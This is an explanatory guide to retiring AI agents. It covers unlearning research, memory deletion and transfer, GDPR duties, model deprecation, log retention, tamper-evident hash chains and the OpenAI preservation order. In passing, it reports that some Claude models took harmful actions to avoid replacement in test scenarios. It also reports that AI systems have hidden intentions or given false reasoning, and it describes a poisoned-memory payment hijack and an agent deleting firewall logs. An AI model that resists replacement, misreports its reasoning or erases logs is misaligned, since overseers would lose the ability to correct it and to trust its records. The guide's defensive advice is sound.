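*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested how well four of these methods removed 1% of the TOFU set. All four seemed to work to some degree when the questions were straightforward. Questions reworded to draw out the supposedly forgotten facts succeeded, on average, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing. These figures are approximate because another AI model judged how much each answer leaked, but they strongly suggest that the facts had not been removed.

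*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also recovered supposedly unlearned facts, by emphasising certain key words in the prompt without changing the model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that a simple linear calculation could extract forgotten information from a model's internal activity, even where the unlearning appeared to have succeeded.

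Some unlearning methods may last better than others. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of the five topics it had unlearned, to see whether its knowledge of the other three would return. After 1,000 training steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions about those three topics. However, the researchers were testing a method they had developed themselves.

Unlearning a fact can also lead a model to invent an answer instead of declining to give one, as in an example from Lin and colleagues. An agent that did this with a bank account number could send money to a stranger.

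For Brandt's adapter, deletion and retraining are clearly better, because the firm can show that the new adapter never received her mails. Unlearning makes more sense for a company that trains large models and can't afford to retrain them from scratch, and even then it shouldn't be the only safeguard. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that deletion research has focused much more on model weights than on removing a fact from every part of an agent's memory. This is unfortunate for a firm like Pritchard's, which rents its model and keeps most of its learned state in databases.

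### Delete, archive or pass on

Deleting what a retired agent has learned should be the default, but it can remove information that is still useful. The purchasing agent may have learned that one supplier closes every August or that the catalogue now lists valves in boxes of fifty. If nobody recorded this elsewhere, the new order system may repeat mistakes the old agent had stopped making.

An archive is for material the firm has a definite reason to keep, such as evidence for a dispute. The archive should be a sealed copy that no agent can search, with a named owner and a deletion date. The chance that material might be useful one day isn't a good enough reason to keep it, because a stolen archive still exposes suppliers' details.

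Passing the whole memory to a successor preserves the most know-how, but it also passes on everything that was wrong with the memory. A safer method is for Pritchard and the engineer to select what the successor needs and test it first:

| Risk | Example | Test before the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | An old note gives the price of a single valve | Compare prices, units and delivery rules with the supplier's current documents |
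| Poisoned entry | A thief's account number is stored under Keller's name | Confirm bank details by phone; run payment tasks with and without the entry in an isolated copy |
| Personal data | A note gives Brandt's home address and mentions her illness | Ask whether the new task needs each detail, remove the rest, then search for what should have gone |
| Outdated authority | A rule allows payments to Keller without asking | Send an invoice above the limit and check that the successor asks for approval |
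| Lost know-how | The successor doesn't know about the August closure | Repeat twenty past orders with and without the selected notes, and have a buyer compare the mistakes |

The AEPD suggests automatically checking a working agent's memory for harmful content, outdated entries, contradictions and stray credentials. The same checks would be a good first filter when memory is transferred. But the experiments on poisoned memory found that a filter can't distinguish a thief's account number from a genuine one, so the phone call is still necessary.

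Some notes contain both know-how and personal data. For example, "Ring Brandt before eight, because she then drives her son to school" contains a useful instruction and a family detail the successor doesn't need. A person can shorten it to "Ring Brandt before eight". Copying the note unchanged would be quicker, but the firm would then have to find and remove the family detail from two systems.

A successor that can read Pritchard's old mail could, like the agent in the Keller case, save deleted details again. The engineer should therefore limit how far back the successor can search, or clean the mailbox as well.

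### What data-protection law requires

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, including when it no longer needs the data for the original purpose. The organisation normally has one month to respond. It can refuse to erase data that another law requires it to keep, such as invoices it needs for tax. Even if nobody asks, it mustn't keep personal data longer than it needs to, so retiring an agent is a reason to review everything the agent stored.

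The AEPD applies these duties directly to agents. It expects organisations to design an agent's memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights to see, correct and erase their data, and it notes that outside services may also hold copies. It also recommends strict retention periods for each category of data and each component. In a footnote, it distinguishes letting users switch off an agent's memory from telling the agent in a prompt to ignore what it has stored. Xie and colleagues' test results support that distinction.

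In *Tech futures*, which sets out its early thoughts on agentic AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. It also warns that a complex system can make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

Model weights are a harder legal question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that authorities should judge claims of anonymity case by case. Brandt's adapter could therefore still contain her personal data after the firm deletes the 40 mails. Given the results on unlearning, the firm would find it difficult to argue otherwise without testing the adapter.

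If an organisation processed personal data unlawfully, an authority can order their deletion even when nobody has complained. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, an article on the opinion, notes that deletion may be technically complex for a model. According to *AI development meets GDPR*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that deploys somebody else's model should make its own appropriate assessment if the model retains unlawfully processed personal data.

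If Brandt asks the firm to erase her data on 1 March, then by 1 April it should have deleted her data from the memory, the summary, the mail index and the evaluation set, replaced the adapter, and contacted the outside companies that hold copies. It can keep her invoices for tax. Its reply should tell her what it has kept and why, and mention any backup that will hold her details until it expires.

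### Retiring the model is a separate decision

The pump firm and the model provider each have to dispose of what they control. The model continues to serve the provider's other customers after the firm retires its agent, and the firm's supplier memory and mail index remain in place if the provider retires the model.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, along with those of any model it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic gives several reasons. Researchers can still learn from old models, and some users value a particular one. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other option, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make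 this less likely. It also thinks models may have morally relevant preferences, though it considers this speculative.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and keeps a report, without promising to act on the preferences it records. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has kept Opus 3 available after retirement, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that this is an exception and future models have no such guarantee. A firm that wants to reproduce an old agent's decision therefore can't count on access to its model, even if the weights still exist.

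The commitment is a sensible exception to deletion by default, because nobody can easily recreate a large model once its weights are gone, and storing them costs Anthropic little. The same reasoning only weakly supports keeping the purchasing agent's memory, since the firm can ask suppliers for their details again and has no research use for Brandt's address. The case for keeping an adapter falls between these two. Investigators might need it to reproduce an incident, so the firm can archive it for that purpose until the investigation ends.

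Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights doesn't cover what would happen if an authority ordered the company to erase personal data from them. Because so much information survives unlearning, Anthropic might have to choose between keeping the model and complying with the order.

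## Which records must outlast the agent, and for how long?

After the purchasing agent's credentials and memory are gone, people may still ask what it did. A tax inspector might query a payment, Keller might sue over its unpaid invoices, or Anna Brandt might ask who received her bank details. The firm can answer only from records it has kept, so it has to choose which to keep before it deletes the rest.

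### Records and working state

A record explains what the agent did, while working state could let the agent or someone else act again. The firm should keep records and destroy working state, but many items contain both.

| Item | What explains the past | What could let an agent act again | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment token | Its identifier, limits and dates | The token itself | Keep the details; destroy the token |
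| Two o'clock timer | The schedule | The scheduled job | Note the schedule; delete the job |
| Standing instructions | The text | The same text, loaded into a new agent | Keep a read-only copy |
| Supplier memory | Entries behind a disputed payment | Any entry a successor can search | Seal the relevant entries in an archive; delete the rest |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls and results | Passwords or tokens that appear in them | Remove the secrets; keep the rest |

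Logs are the easiest of these records to misjudge because they can contain secrets. An agent may print a key in an error message or receive a password by email, and the Drift attackers searched stolen records for such secrets. Before archiving the logs, the engineer should search them for keys and passwords and cancel any that still work.

### The retirement file

The Australian addendum and the six agencies' guidance don't list the records to keep about a retired agent, so an organisation has to write its own list. A reasonable minimum would be:

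| Part | Contents | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owners | Account identifiers; sponsors and technical owners, with dates | Pritchard, her deputy and the engineer |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tools and settings, with the date of each change | The instructions before and after the Keller hijack |
| Permissions | What each credential opened, and when | Payments of up to €500 an invoice |
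| Delegation records | Who passed authority to whom, and when it expired | Pritchard to the main agent to the payment sub-agent |
| Consequential actions | Anything that moved money, sent data outside, deleted something or affected a person's rights | Every order and payment, but not every price lookup |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what the screen displayed | Pritchard's approvals above €500 |
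| Incidents | Timeline, cause, harm, repairs and notices | The Keller hijack |
| Disposal certificates | What someone deleted, how, and who checked | The memory vendor's confirmation and the engineer's search |
| Closure decision | Who retired the agent, why, and what remains unresolved | The signed record of 17 March |

Some of these records should already exist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to log changes to an agent's identity and privileges, and to prohibit unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. If the firm has followed that advice, the engineer can export most of the permissions and delegation records. The engineer should export them before closing any outside accounts, because the firm may lose access to a vendor's logs when the contract ends.

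The file also needs an owner. If the agent spent money, the head of finance is a better choice than Pritchard, who may leave a year after the agent is shut down.

### Why rerunning the agent isn't enough

An auditor might ask in 2029 why the agent paid €450 to an unfamiliar account. The firm would need the same model, memory, mail and catalogue to reproduce the decision, and it would probably no longer have any of them.

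The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because the model's behaviour is partly random and because its context and surroundings vary. Small chances of a difference add up over a long task. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would match only about 60% of the time. Reruns can help responders test a suspected cause, such as a poisoned memory entry, but they can't establish what happened during the incident.

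The firm therefore has to keep the original outputs and tool results. In the valve case, if the log recorded only the agent's catalogue query, an investigator could not tell whether the catalogue gave the wrong unit or the agent ignored the right one. The agencies recommend logging tool results in a form people can read, which matters even more once the software that displayed them is gone.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This text can give an investigator useful leads, but the model generates it just as it generates the action, and it may omit what influenced the choice. For example, the agent might correctly write that Keller's invoice matches its order and is due for payment, but not mention that the account number came from a forged email. Some providers supply only a summary of the reasoning, which removes more detail.

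The recorded reasoning can also be false. The agencies report that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions. The retirement file should therefore label the reasoning as the agent's own account and keep the payment service's log beside it. Long reasoning makes logs large and repetitive, so the firm could keep the reasoning only for consequential actions and incidents.

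### Protecting the log from alteration

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions, usually until a set date. An administrator may still be able to turn that protection off, so the firm also needs a way to detect changes. One way is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint is computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Real systems use a cryptographic function that covers the whole entry, and finding a different entry with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A toy version can show the principle. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the payment in euros and keep the last three digits:

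| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes €45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €450 | 7 × 0 + 450 = 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 2 | €450 | 7 × 450 + 450 = 3,600 | 600 | 195 |
| 3 | €380 | 7 × 600 + 380 = 4,580 | 580 | 745 |

If a thief changes the amount in entry 2, its stored fingerprint of 600 no longer matches. If he replaces 600 with 195, entry 3 fails the check instead, because its fingerprint should now be 745. He has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change.

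A thief who controls the whole log can do this in seconds, and the forged chain will pass every check. He can also delete the most recent entries, since the remaining ones still match each other. The firm should therefore send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to somebody outside his reach, such as its auditor, perhaps every hour. If the auditor holds "three entries, 580", a three-entry log that ends in 745 must be a forgery. The thief could still rewrite anything added since the last copy was sent.

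A valid chain also doesn't show that its entries were true when written. A hijacked agent that can add to the log can add false entries and leave the chain valid. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs. For the purchasing agent, the software that passes on its tool calls would write the entries, and the payment service would keep its own records. Denying write access would also have protected the firewall logs that the patching agent deleted in the agencies' example.

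### What the law requires

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the EU AI Act with the July 2026 changes marked, contains these retention rules for high-risk systems:

| Article | Who must keep records | What they must keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical and quality-management documents, decisions by outside assessors, and the declaration of conformity | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
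| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | A period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | The same as for the provider |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26 covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet. A system's purpose may require a longer period, and other EU or national law can set a different one. The minimum is often mistaken for a general rule. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 26* page describes the duty as keeping logs "for at least six months" and omits the exceptions, which are in the full text below it. A firm that applies six months to every agent's logs could break a tax or financial rule by deleting some too early, or keep personal data without a good reason.

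The ten-year period in Article 18 starts when the system is released, not when it is retired. If a provider puts a recruitment agent into service in February 2028 and retires it in 2036, it has to keep the documents for about two more years. If it retires the agent in 2039, the period will already have ended. Under the Act, each member state decides how authorities can still get the documents if the provider goes bankrupt.

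Financial institutions have to keep the logs of high-risk systems with the other documents that EU financial-services law requires, which can mean keeping them for much longer than six months. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires investment firms to keep records of conversations and messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. That includes messages in which an agent takes a client's order.

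A log that satisfies the AI Act may not have enough detail for a lawsuit. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. These purposes don't include settling a dispute with a supplier.

The GDPR limits storage to what an organisation needs but sets no fixed number of months, so the firm must have a reason for each period. A legal duty is one such reason, and the need to pursue or defend a legal claim is another. The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so the firm could use a schedule like this:

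| Record | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, payments and approvals | The end of the national tax and accounting period | Legal duty |
| Ordinary prompts and price lookups | 12 months after retirement | Late complaints and one annual audit |
| Evidence from the Keller hijack | The time limit for a claim has passed | A possible lawsuit |
| The rest of the retirement file | The last payment record expires | It explains those payments |

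The firm should also practise retrieving records from the archive. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover a particular AI system. It cites no survey to support this, but the firm can easily check for the gap by asking someone to find one old payment and the instructions in force on the day it was made.

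### Keeping evidence while deleting personal data

Suppose Brandt asks for erasure, and her details appear in an order log that the firm needs for tax. Keeping the whole log and deleting the whole log would both be wrong. The firm has several ways to separate what it needs from what it doesn't:

| Method | For Brandt's data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Remove her mobile number but keep the order and amount | People may miss details in free text |
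| Separate key | Encrypt her details with their own key, then destroy it | Fails if anyone has a readable copy |
| Restricted access | Let only finance and one lawyer open the archive | The data still exists, so someone could steal it |
| Expiry date | Delete the invoice automatically when the tax period ends | May destroy evidence if a dispute has begun |
| Legal hold | Suspend that deletion while a dispute lasts | Can continue for years if nobody reviews it |

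Redaction conflicts with the hash chain, because removing a phone number changes the entry's fingerprint. The engineer can avoid this by encrypting personal details before they enter the log and calculating the fingerprints from the encrypted text. Destroying the key then makes the details unreadable without changing any fingerprints. Replacing a phone number with a plain fingerprint of it is unsafe, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

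The Australian Government's addendum covers this conflict less carefully. An engineer who read its phrase "properly removed or repurposed" as an instruction to delete an agent's logs might destroy the only evidence of how the agent decided a benefit claim. Repurposing is also risky, because training a successor on old logs would use people's data for a new purpose. The AI Act's log rules start from the opposite default by setting a minimum retention period. The addendum leaves the rest of Australia's AI technical standard in force, and the country's Archives Act restricts the destruction of official records, so the sensible reading is that agencies should archive the logs they need before clearing the agent's own storage. The addendum would be safer if it stated this directly.

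### The preservation order against OpenAI

The copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI shows that a legal hold can override ordinary deletion. The case concerns ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, rather than an agent's logs. But an agent built on such a service depends on the same deletion promises.

In January 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request to preserve all output logs. She asked OpenAI whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. She then ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required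 it (Wang, 2025).

OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and broke its privacy commitments. The publishers worried that people who used ChatGPT to copy articles might be more likely to delete their chats, in which case the remaining logs would understate the copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein accepted a version of the publishers' argument in June and left the order in place.

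| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | OpenAI must keep all output logs it would otherwise delete |
| 27 May 2025 | The court clarifies that the order excludes ChatGPT Enterprise |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to keep newly deleted logs ends |
| 9 October 2025 | The court approves the parties' agreement on the logs already kept |

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were.

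During the hold, OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or replies, but it did affect other API customers. If the pump firm's agent had sent Brandt's mail through the API in June 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted its copy within 30 days. Under the order, it would have had to keep that copy until at least late September because of a lawsuit unrelated to Brandt or the firm.

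The firm should therefore tell people that a provider normally deletes its copies within a certain time, not that it always will. Zero retention would avoid the problem, but any investigation would then have to rely entirely on the firm's own logs.

The case continued after the order ended. In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In its formal reply in August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

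In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. They also suggest proposing narrower limits to the court, supported by figures on cost and privacy. This is one law firm's reading of one case, and the parties negotiated the narrower terms themselves. But the advice fits the case, since Wang had asked about separating the data four months before she ordered OpenAI to keep everything.

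The pump firm can prepare a much smaller version. Suppose Keller's lawyer writes on 1 March 2028 to claim the missing €900, and the agent's ordinary logs are due to expire on 17 March. That same day, the firm should pause deletion of Keller's mail, the related payments and memory entries, and the instructions in force at the time. It should also ask any vendor with copies to do the same. Everything unrelated can expire on schedule. If one of the preserved logs also mentions Brandt, the firm's lawyer should keep the original under restricted access and give Keller a redacted copy.

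The hold should specify its scope, who is responsible for it and how often it will be reviewed, perhaps every three months. When the dispute ends, that person should release the hold in writing, and the firm should delete any held records whose normal expiry date has passed.
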